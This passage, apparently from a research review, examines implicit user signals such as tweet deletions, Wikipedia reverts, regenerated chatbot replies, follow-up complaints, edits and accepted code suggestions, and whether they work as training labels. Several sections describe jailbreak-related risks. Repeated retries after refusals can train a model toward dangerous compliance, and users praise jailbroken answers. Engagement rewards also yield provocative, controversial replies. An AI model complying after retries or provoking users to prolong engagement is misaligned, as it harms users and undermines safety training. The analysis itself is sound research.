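Deletion has a wider range of causes than undo. The largest studies come from Twitter (now X), where people delete their own words, often with an audience in mind. Their motives will not carry over directly to the deletion of an assistant's answer. But the studies do test an inference that any training scheme based on deletion has to make, that if an item is missing, its owner thought it was bad.

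Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues (2013), in *Tweets are forever*, collected 1.6 million deleted tweets from 292,000 users over one week and compared them with tweets that stayed up. They found differences in the apps people used, the days they posted and their emotional vocabulary, but no substantial differences on several other measures. The differences that exist can be slight. Bhattacharya and Ganguly (2016), in *Characterizing Deleted Tweets and Their Authors*, found that swear words made up 1.21% of the vocabulary in deleted tweets and 0.93% in the others.

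Later studies tried to isolate regret by first removing deletions with a more ordinary explanation. Bhattacharya, Ghosh and Ganguly (2022), in *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter*, studied 43 million tweets from August 2015, about 11% of which had disappeared by early September. Twitter had no edit button at the time, so fixing a typo meant deleting the tweet and posting it again. The researchers looked for a near-copy of each deleted tweet among the author's next three tweets and classified 14% of deletions as such corrections. They removed these, along with retweets, automated posts and tweets in other languages.

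They then gave three graduate students 100 deleted tweets and 100 that had stayed up, and asked whether the author might regret each one. A majority thought so for 16 of the deleted tweets and 6 of the others. Some people who deleted the other 84 may have regretted them for reasons an outsider could not see. A developer who checks deletions of an assistant's answers against hired raters' judgements would face the same difficulty.

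The samples also give a rough idea of how often people leave regrettable tweets up. Users had deleted about 7% of the tweets in the cleaned data. If the two samples were representative, about 1.1% of the total looked regrettable and were deleted (0.07 × 0.16), while about 5.6% looked regrettable and stayed up (0.93 × 0.06). Roughly five out of six regrettable-looking tweets therefore stayed up through the five weeks in which the researchers recorded deletions. The true proportion could be quite different, because the samples are small and the students were guessing at other people's feelings. Still, the fact that a tweet stayed up was weak evidence that its author was happy with it.

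Zhou, Wang and Chen (2016), in *Tweet Properly*, got a similar result from a larger sample. After excluding retweets, corrections and the accounts of people who delete in bulk, they read 4,000 deleted tweets and found an identifiable reason for regret in about 18%. Most of these involved cursing, sex, relationships or negative feelings. Tweets with no identifiable reason included "Lol I love my dad". Some of the unexplained tweets had linked to photographs that the researchers could no longer see, so 18% may underestimate regret overall.

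Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a tweet's content predicts its deletion. They trained several classifiers to find the deleted tweets in a set of 20,000, half of them deleted and all containing potentially regrettable material. When the classifiers used only the kind of material in a tweet, about 54–55% of the tweets they labelled as deleted had been deleted, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding each author's history of deletions raised this to 71–78%. Deletion seems to depend heavily on a person's habits, so training an assistant to avoid it may teach the assistant more about its users than about which answers are good.

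A few people can also contribute a large share of the data. In an earlier step, Zhou and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of users accounted for 17% of deleted tweets. Many of these users periodically cleared out their accounts, and others ran fan or entertainment accounts. If a developer gave each deletion equal weight, the users who delete the most would have a disproportionate influence on the assistant.

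### The reasons people give for deleting

*Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (Minaei, Mondal and Kate, 2020) surveyed 191 social media users in the United States and Europe, because content analysis can only suggest motives. Of these users, 156 had deleted at least one post. They could give several reasons for deleting, so the percentages below are shares of people, not deletions. The last column adds an invented parallel from a chat assistant's history.

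| Reason for deleting a post | People who gave it | A possible parallel with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It had become irrelevant with time | 64% | Deleting a packing list after the trip |
| Correcting spelling, grammar or facts | 49% | Deleting a mistyped request and starting again |
| It did not get enough attention | 29% | None |
| Tidying a profile for a new job | 23% | Removing career advice from a shared account |
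| Tidying a profile for a new relationship | 23% | Removing messages about a former partner |
| Removing sexual, drug or alcohol content | 12% | Removing a helpful answer to a private question |
| Removing embarrassing content | 6% | Removing a chat about an embarrassing mistake |

Each of these parallels could occur even when the answer was good. A deletion for privacy could even be a sign of a good answer, because people may be most anxious to remove a conversation in which they confided a lot and received useful help. The figure for embarrassment is probably too low, since it was not one of the survey's options and the researchers counted it only when people wrote it in. Neither the survey nor the Twitter studies show what share of deletions people make for privacy. The clearest shares of deletions are the 14% made for corrections and, among the deletions left after cleaning, the 16–18%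 in which readers could see a reason for regret.

But people tend to read more into deletions than these reasons justify. In the same survey, 51% agreed that deleting a post indicates its content is sensitive, damaging or embarrassing to its owner. A developer who treats a deleted answer as a bad one makes a similar inference with less justification, because the user did not write the answer and may have nothing against it.

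The timing of a deletion might help separate some of these motives. Participants who had deleted posts estimated that, on average, 24% of their deletions came within two minutes of posting and 35% after more than a week. Minaei and colleagues link the early deletions to corrections and the late ones to posts that had lost their relevance. The likely meaning of the deletions in a dataset therefore depends on how long after posting they were tracked.

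Sometimes a log does not show who deleted something. Díaz Ferreyra, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Regret, Delete, (Do Not) Repeat*, studied 3.67 million tweets about COVID-19 symptoms from the first months of the pandemic. About 24% of those containing personal pronouns were gone a year later, but either the users who posted them or Twitter could have removed them. An assistant's provider may also remove conversations under a retention policy or at an employer's request. If the log records only that a conversation is missing, a developer could mistake a routine removal for a user's rejection.

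### Reverts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors mostly revert other people's work, so a revert is more like a user's verdict on an assistant's work than deleting one's own tweet is. Developers have also used reverts as training labels on a large scale. ORES, a service introduced by the Wikimedia Foundation in 2015, scored edits so that volunteers looking for vandalism could check the most suspicious ones first. The edit history supplied free labels in every language, and some ORES models learned from it by treating reverted edits as bad work and surviving edits as good.

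But editors revert for many reasons other than damage. They disagree about what an article should cover, enforce rules on sources that a newcomer has never heard of, or restore an old version and lose several good edits along with a bad one. They also examine edits by newcomers and people without accounts more closely, and revert more of them. A model trained on those reverts can learn to treat the lack of an established account as a sign of bad work. If volunteers then use the model's scores to decide which edits to check, they will find more to revert among the same people, and those reverts can become the next set of labels.

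The people most at risk were newcomers who meant well. To distinguish them from vandals, ORES's developers had volunteers label samples of edits by hand, judging separately whether each edit was damaging and whether its author had acted in good faith. Someone who breaks a table while adding a correct date has made a damaging edit in good faith, and needs help more than a warning. A revert would look the same in the log whether it removed that edit or deliberate abuse.

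The volunteers also labelled edits that nobody had reverted, so the developers had examples of good work that a person had looked at, which reverts alone cannot provide. The labels still depended on the volunteers' own ideas of damage and good faith, and they took far more effort to collect than reverts. For an assistant, the two equivalent questions would be whether the output was bad and whether the request had given the assistant a fair chance to do better.

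### Undo compared with deletion

A quick undo is better evidence than a deletion that the user has just had some difficulty. In the two laboratory experiments, 226 of the 231 usable undo episodes involved a problem, compared with 40 of the 103 erase episodes. But an undo does not by itself show that the assistant caused the difficulty, and the experiments do not show how often people at work press undo because they have changed their minds.

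Developers could measure this for an assistant by adapting Akers and colleagues' method. They would replay a sample of undos to users soon afterwards and ask whether the output was wrong, the request was wrong or the user had wanted something else. The answers would give an estimate of f, and of how much weight an undo deserves, for each kind of task. Developers would also need to replay some changes that users had kept, because a sample of undos leaves out errors that users missed.

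Deletion alone does not justify a negative label. Its most common causes have little to do with quality, and even trained readers could explain only a small share of the deletions they examined. A developer has a better case for a negative label when the user also complained about the answer, or deleted it within seconds and made the same request again, though most of the evidence then comes from what the user did besides deleting.

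## Regenerated answers and follow-up complaints in chat

A chat answer usually changes nothing that the user could undo, so someone who dislikes it has to ask again by pressing a button for another answer, rewording the request or saying what was wrong. Like an undo, these actions reject the answer, but the next request can also show what the user originally wanted.

### Early use in voice assistants

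By 2019, Amazon was using such reactions to improve its voice assistant, Alexa. In one typical failure, a user asked for the band Imagine Dragons, the speech recogniser transcribed the request as "play maj and dragons", and Alexa replied that it could not find the artist. Some users then gave up, while others repeated the name more clearly and got their music. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learned from the users who succeeded to help those who gave up.

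They took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and grouped requests into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between one request and the next. A session ended in failure if the user interrupted Alexa with a command such as "stop", or gave up after Alexa had failed to handle the request. All other sessions counted as successes. For each request s, the system then looked for the request t with the highest value of

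P(success | t) × Σₙ Pₙ(t | s),

where Pₙ(t | s) is the probability that a user who starts with s is asking for t after n more attempts. If the best t differed from s, Alexa replaced the request with it, without asking the user.

In a live test lasting over two weeks, these replacements cut the rate of defective interactions by more than 30%. Annotators judged 93.4% of a sample of 5,679 replacements to be accurate. One inaccurate replacement changed a request for Lil Wayne's *Carter Five* to *Carter Four*. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request may often have failed for a time, so users asked for a similar album instead. The system could not distinguish users who had successfully rephrased their request from those who had settled for something else.

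Success also became harder to interpret once the system was running, because users were reacting to its replacements. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), also from the Alexa team, reports that ignoring this leads to both wrong and missed replacements over time.

### The Chai experiment

Chai Research tested regeneration as a training signal on its app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues published the results in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* in March 2023. If a user asked for another version of a reply, the researchers labelled the original 0, assuming the user had found it neither satisfactory nor engaging. They labelled every other reply 1, and trained a reward model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before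 it.

The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model called GPT-J, tuned on novels. It wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself was not retrained.

The main test lasted 30 days and assigned new users to four groups. The first group had the chatbot without a reward model. In each of the other three, a reward model selected the replies. One model was trained to predict whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would not retry, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows changes relative to the first group. Retention is the share of users still using the chatbot on day 30.

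| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would have stayed without a reward model, a 24.7% gain means about 12.5% stayed with one.

The 24.7% gain in retention, with a reported uncertainty of 4.5 points, is good evidence that retries carry information about which replies bring people back. If people had pressed retry for reasons unrelated to the reply, the reward model would have picked among the four candidates more or less at random, and retention would have stayed about the same. Conversation length hardly changed, so it seems to miss much of the information in retries. The evidence that combining the two labels works better than using retries alone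 is weaker, because the difference of 5.6 points is not much larger than the uncertainty in either figure.

Although individual retries helped to train a reward model, the overall retry rate was a poor guide to retention. It fell by about 8% in all three of Chai's groups, while one version raised retention by 12% and another by 30%. The rate fell slightly more with the model that predicted continuation than with the one that predicted retries.

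Higher retention does not show that users were better off. People may return to a companion chatbot because they enjoy it or out of a habit they would rather break, and retention counts both. A user could also regret the whole month without ever having regenerated a reply.

The size of the gain may not carry over to current assistants either. GPT-J was a small model even for its time, and choosing among its replies may have helped mainly by removing the worst ones. In a separate test with star ratings, a reward model that learned to avoid one-star replies lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while one that learned to pick out four-star replies lengthened them by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. An assistant that seldom writes one-star replies would gain less from this filtering. Irvine and colleagues also found that an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%,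 so even a reward model that judged text perfectly would miss some of what affects users' behaviour.

Meta later gave user behaviour a smaller role in training similar chatbots. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They mention regeneration as one indicator of users' experience, but the only behavioural predictions they kept were whether the user would continue within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They used these predictions only to select training examples. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators, because the behavioural data stayed noisy after extensive filtering. Meta still aimed to increase engagement, and seven of the eight publicly released versions did so.

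### Side effects of the chosen signal

Chai's "conversation continues" label rewards any reply the user answers, even an annoying one. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, measured how this can affect a chatbot. They used 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, to train a separate classifier on each of several signs that a reply was good. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and one of the classifiers chose among them.

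Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's. The researchers used a language model to check the replies for controversial or unfriendly content, and its labels matched theirs more than 90% of the time. The second column below gives the share of comparisons the new version won minus the share it lost.

| Sign of a good reply | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
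| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User answered at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 5 words and sounded joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that some of the chatbot's replies got a response by provoking the user. Long user responses are a similarly flawed signal, since people can write at length when they are angry. Using the joy signal halved the share of controversial chatbot replies, but this may not always be an improvement because people sometimes want to discuss painful or contentious subjects.

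They did not test regeneration as a signal, and its side effects could be different. A provocative reply might keep a conversation going and still lead the user to press retry, which could be one reason Chai's two labels worked well together.

### Why people ask for another answer

Chai's label counts every regenerated reply as a failure, whatever the user's reason for retrying. The examples in this table are invented, and the clues in the last column would need testing against users' own explanations.

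| Reason for regenerating | Example | Was the first answer at fault? | Possible clue in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad answer | A summary gives the wrong date | Yes | The user continues from the second answer |
| Wanting variety | A shop owner collects ideas for a slogan | No | Many retries, with several answers copied |
| Curiosity | A user wonders whether the assistant will say the same thing twice | No | The user goes back to the first answer |
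| A refusal | The assistant declines to discuss a medicine | Only if it should have answered | The first answer is a refusal |
| A technical fault | The answer stops halfway through a sentence | Perhaps not, if the connection failed | An error code or a missing ending |

The mix of reasons for regenerating an answer must differ between products. A user of a role-playing app may regenerate a good reply to see another turn in the story, while someone who asks for a tax deadline has little use for variety. If a developer trained one reward model on regenerations from both kinds of product, the model could learn to score storytelling below answers to tax questions.

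Retries after a refusal can end up training a model to comply with dangerous requests. Assistants choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of complying at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A user who wanted the dangerous answer will stop retrying and use it. A developer who treated the last answer as better than an earlier one would then record a preference for complying over refusing.

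Technical faults are easier to separate, because the software often records them. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that looks for conversations with AI agents in which the user seems dissatisfied and sends them for diagnosis. The system gives tool errors, thumbs-down ratings and abrupt endings a weight of 1.0, and signs that depend on interpreting language, such as rephrasing or repeating a question, a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. It multiplies each weight by the detector's confidence and takes the highest result. It sends a session for diagnosis if that result is at least 0.7 or there is an explicit signal, so signs with a weight of 0.5 are never enough, however many there are.

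### How common complaints are

When people type a request again, they usually add feedback or clarification. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Of the messages after the first in a conversation, about 36% asked again with feedback or clarification, 7% repeated the request without adding anything, and 2% expressed satisfaction. Most of the rest were new requests.

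Liu, Zhang and Choi found even more feedback when they read conversations themselves. They labelled every user message in 34 WildChat conversations and about 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Almost all the feedback was negative.

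These numbers do not mean that nearly every answer in a long conversation was bad, because Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, even if the user would not have wanted that information in the first answer. Satisfied users also tend to leave, so users who send a fifth message are more likely to still need something.

Automatic detection was much less reliable than having people read the messages. With the researchers' best instructions, GPT-4o-mini found 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Larger or newer models may do better, but the task is also hard for people. The researchers reached only substantial agreement with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

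A detector with these error rates can still collect many complaints from a large log. The greater danger is treating the messages it doesn't flag as evidence of satisfaction, because they would include most of the complaints.

### What users praise

Some users praise an assistant for breaking its own rules, so praise doesn't reliably identify good examples. Liu and colleagues found that, in both collections, requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. In LMSYS, many of these requests were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something that its safety training should prevent, and users encouraged the model when it complied. An assistant trained to produce whatever users praise would learn partly from these users.

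The pattern was different in WildChat, where more people used the chatbot for everyday tasks. The requests that led to praise were, on average, the clearest and most demanding, so the praise may often have been deserved.

Refusals explained few of the complaints. They made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. This finding applies to typed complaints. Refusals could still play a larger role in retries, because pressing a button repeatedly takes much less effort than arguing with a refusal.

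### Using what the complaint says

A complaint can show both that an answer failed and how to improve it. To test whether such guidance helps in training, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 conversations with negative feedback from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini write better answers. They gave it only the original request in one version, and added the first answer and the complaint in the other. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answers to the original requests.

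Including the complaint helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions written by people. With WildChat data, Vicuna's score rose from 6.38 to 6.86 and Mistral's from 5.77 to 6.32. With LMSYS data, one model improved slightly and the other did not change. On WildBench, which uses longer, more complex requests from real users, including the complaint lowered the score in all four cases. Mistral did worst, falling from 51.7 to 31.8 with WildChat data.

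One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that the WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. Suppose somebody asks how vaccines work and then complains that the answer was too hard for a ten-year-old. The improved answer suits that user, but the training example pairs it with the original question, which does not mention a child. The model learns to guess at unstated wishes. Guessing may help with a short, vague question, but it can lead the model away from detailed instructions. The researchers also suggest that the models may have learned things from the complaints that matter more for easy tasks.

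Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend disagree that follow-up feedback is too noisy to be of much use. In one experiment, they made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, for instance by reversing a cause and its effect, and asked models to improve all 2,000 with and without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. On 1,000 answers that had drawn complaints from real users, feedback raised Gemini's rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

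They argue that earlier studies missed this benefit because of how those studies compared answers. For each model, they took the real cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better answer. It chose the fixed answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% of the time for the smaller one. A judge that has not seen the complaint may overlook the problem and choose the answer with the better style.

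Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results are better supported for inserted errors than for real complaints. They used another automatic judge to decide whether an answer had fixed the problem, and its agreement with human readers had a kappa of 0.81 for inserted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. Their criticism could explain why, in one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a reward model that saw only the original request preferred the answer written with the complaint just 19% of the time. It explains the WildBench results less well, because there the trained models were answering new questions that nobody had complained about.

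The two studies are compatible if a complaint is good evidence of how to fix one answer but much weaker evidence of how to answer the next person. Before running their test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that seemed personal, like the request for a vegan recipe.

### Newer methods for learning from follow-ups

The Meta method that Jin and colleagues describe keeps personal complaints but links each one to the user who made it. A language model rewrites the rejected answer to address the complaint, and the rewrite and the original form a preference pair. During training, the assistant also receives a summary of the user's preferences, drawn from their past conversations. In the vaccine example, it could learn to give simple explanations to a user who often asks on behalf of a child, without giving them to everyone.

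An automatic judge compared the resulting answers with ChatGPT's original ones and tried to predict which the user would prefer. The untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, won 32.5% of the time. Training on answers rewritten without the complaint raised this to 46.3%, and training on answers rewritten using the complaint raised it to 52.0%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of following instructions, the same three win rates were 20.9%, 34.7% and 35.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on rewritten answers, with or without the complaint. Using the complaint added 5.7 percentage points when the judge took the individual user into account, but only 0.5 on the general test.

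Filtering mattered much more than either. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Training raised the score on the user-based test by 23.4 points with the filter and by 2.5 points without it. The filter removes harmful or contradictory feedback, but it also lets an existing reward model's scores override what users say. If that model misses the same corrections as the judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, the filter will discard some of the most informative complaints.

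Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the follow-up message without rewriting the answer or classifying the feedback. They show the model the user's next message and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. The training signal for a token is

A = log [ π(token | conversation, next message) / π(token | conversation) ],

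where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. Training makes a token more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Given that reply, the model would still write "YES" but would be much less likely to continue. If the probability of the token after "YES" falls from 0.4 to 0.1, that token's training signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4. Training then discourages the unwanted words without discouraging the correct one, whereas a single "bad" label would count against the whole answer. If the user had moved on to an unrelated sum, the probabilities would hardly have changed and the model would have learned almost nothing from the message.

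The gains on general tests were modest. Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained feedback raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on a random sample of the same size raised it to 50.7% but slightly lowered scores on difficult maths and coding questions. The method also depends on the model interpreting the follow-up sensibly. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it does not distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, so repeated jailbreak attempts could also influence what the model learns.

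Other researchers have tried different ways of handling the noise. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat and trained a reward model to rate each answer on an ordered scale, without preference pairs. It matched or outperformed conventional reward models, and it improved as the data came from more users. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes learning selectively from each message, because one follow-up can combine a correction with an unrelated request or an instruction that contradicts an earlier one.

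### Follow-ups and model switching in products

OpenAI has said that it trains on a related kind of reversal, in which the user keeps the request but changes the model. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each message. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

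Switching models provides more information than retrying, because the user chooses which model they want instead. If someone gets a quick answer to a hard question and switches to the reasoning model, the router probably chose wrongly. But a user may also switch to the fast model because they are tired of waiting, even though the slow one would have given a better answer. A router that learned only from switches would treat its original choice as a mistake and send similar questions to the fast model in future. Training it on measured correctness too could counteract that, at least for questions whose answers OpenAI can check.

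Switching also requires users to know that a different model might help. During the backlash after GPT-5's launch, when critics blamed its router for poor performance, Fortune (2025) reported that many people had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. These users could dislike an answer without realising that the choice of model was the problem. In December 2025, OpenAI made the fast model the default for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, and stopped switching them automatically to reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to expect faster to mean better, which is often wrong for AI. If so, many of them would not switch away from a quick, poor answer.

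Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has reported using follow-up complaints to measure the effect of live training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and can release an updated version every five hours. In a live comparison, training reduced the rate of dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, so some users may have complained less because they waited less.

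## Edits, rejected suggestions and code that survives

An edit supplies a better answer, where a complaint might only describe one. Suppose an assistant drafts an email to a user's friend that opens "Dear Daniel, I hope this message finds you well", and the user changes this to "Hi Dan" and sends the rest as it is. The edit shows that the greeting was the problem, provides a replacement, and suggests that the other sentences were good enough to send. Undoing the draft would have rejected every sentence. The developer still has to work out whether the user wants informal greetings in every email or only in emails to friends.

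### Turning edits into a written preference

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes PRELUDE, a framework in which a language model writes a description of the user's preferences based on past edits and follows it in later drafts. The model's weights stay the same, because fine-tuning a separate model for each user would be expensive and could weaken safeguards the developer had already tested. Users can also read and correct the description.

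Their algorithm, CIPHER, finds the past documents most similar to the new one, merges the preferences stored with them, and adds the result to the prompt. After the user edits the draft, a language model proposes a preference that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores it for next time. In the email example, this might be "informal, with a short greeting", which CIPHER could then apply to emails to other friends but not to a report for the user's manager.

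If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preference it has just used, so an unedited draft counts as confirmation. Coactive learning normally makes no update in this case, which is safer when users send drafts without reading them.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes. GPT-4 simulated the user, with a different hidden preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a tweet with emojis for scientific abstracts. It first checked whether each draft met the preference and edited only the drafts that did not, because GPT-4 always changed something when asked to edit directly.

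The table shows how many tokens the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents. For each method with several versions, the table gives the best result on each task.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, inferred from early edits, for all documents | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Similar past edits added to the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
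| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference added to the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Applying one preference to all summaries was worse than learning nothing, probably because a style that suits one kind of document can be wrong for another. CIPHER still did much worse than a system given the true preference. In the version that did best on summaries, the inferred description was closer to the correct hidden preference than to any other 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

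Only small checks involved people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and 73% of the time they preferred CIPHER's summary to the one written with past edits in the prompt. Three other people edited summaries by hand and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. But the researchers told these three which preference to apply, so the test does not show how well CIPHER would infer people's own preferences.

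### Three uses of the same edits

An edit can provide a preference pair, a text to imitate or an amount of editing to reduce. Misra and colleagues compared these uses on tasks adapted from PRELUDE, with a language model simulating the user. They collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each of two simulated users, and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on them. The "strong" user edited each draft to fit every part of a hidden preference, while the "weak" user applied only a random selection of those parts each time. The strong user then edited 200 new drafts from each trained model.

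The table gives the average amount of editing relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better. The column headings show which user's edits the model learned from.

| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring the edited text (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
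| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitating the strong user's edited summaries helped much more than imitating the weak user's. This fits the theory, because the weak user's texts still had many of the original faults. DPO did better than imitation with the weak user's edits, but on the strong user's summaries it was worse than no training. Misra and colleagues noticed that DPO-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. They trimmed this repetition before measuring the edits, but it suggests that the training had also gone wrong in other ways.

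They analysed reinforcement learning from the editing cost only in theory, because it was difficult to implement. The cost did play a part in the last method, which chose a model for each new document by finding the lowest value of

C/N − α√(log t / N),

where C is the total editing cost of that model's drafts so far, N is how many drafts it has written, t is the number of documents so far, and α is a constant. The second term favours models that have had few chances, so that one bad draft does not rule a model out. Using edits to choose between trained models requires much less data than using them to train a new one.

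Neither set of experiments shows how well these methods would work with ordinary editing. The simulated users edited to satisfy a fixed style preference, whereas people also correct facts and add news that arrived after the draft.

### Accepting and rejecting suggestions

Programming tools collect a simpler kind of feedback when they suggest code as the user types. Cursor's Tab model predicts the user's next change, which the user can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on users' responses to its suggestions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day and has to recognise when to suggest nothing.

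They illustrate the reward with a model that should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns an average reward of 0.15. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other parts of the code.

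The training needs users' responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version and collects the data for the next training step within two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If these are relative changes on similar work, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. They would see about 210 fewer unwanted suggestions. The main benefit was probably fewer distractions rather than more useful code.

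The illustrative reward treats every displayed suggestion as either accepted or rejected, so one that the user overlooks counts as rejected. If users notice half of a certain kind of suggestion and accept 40% of those they notice, p is 0.2. The model would learn to withhold these suggestions even though users who saw them often found them useful. JetBrains, another maker of programming tools, counts explicit cancellations separately from suggestions that the user ignores. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines a cancellation as pressing escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor, because these actions are more likely than continued typing to reflect frustration.

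Acceptance is an uncertain signal too, because users can change their minds once the code is in the file. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of students using code completion, notes that this makes rejection hard to measure. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users of a tool for writing automation scripts initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions. The rate fell to 49.1% when suggestions that users later deleted or heavily edited were no longer counted as accepted. About a quarter of the initial acceptances would have been misleading as positive labels.

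### How long accepted code lasts

Persistence measures whether accepted code is still in place after a set time. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of GitHub Copilot, checked accepted completions after 30 seconds and after 2, 5 and 10 minutes. It counted a completion as "mostly unchanged" if its Levenshtein distance from the original was less than 33%. The study measured persistence because developers lose time both reviewing a wrong completion and deleting it later.

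The study also counted the characters in accepted completions, which gives a ten-line function more weight than a closing bracket. A developer can combine the two measures by counting only the accepted characters that remain. If a user accepts a 200-character completion and 150 of those characters are still there ten minutes later, it counts as 150.

There is no standard observation window for persistence. The Copilot study measured it over several windows because it was unclear which was best, and *Full Line Code Completion* (2024), about a JetBrains tool, also notes that definitions vary. A ten-minute window is long enough to exclude code that the user accepted but immediately decided against. A bug that appears when somebody runs the program the next morning would not affect any of these measures.

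### From an agent's edit to a commit

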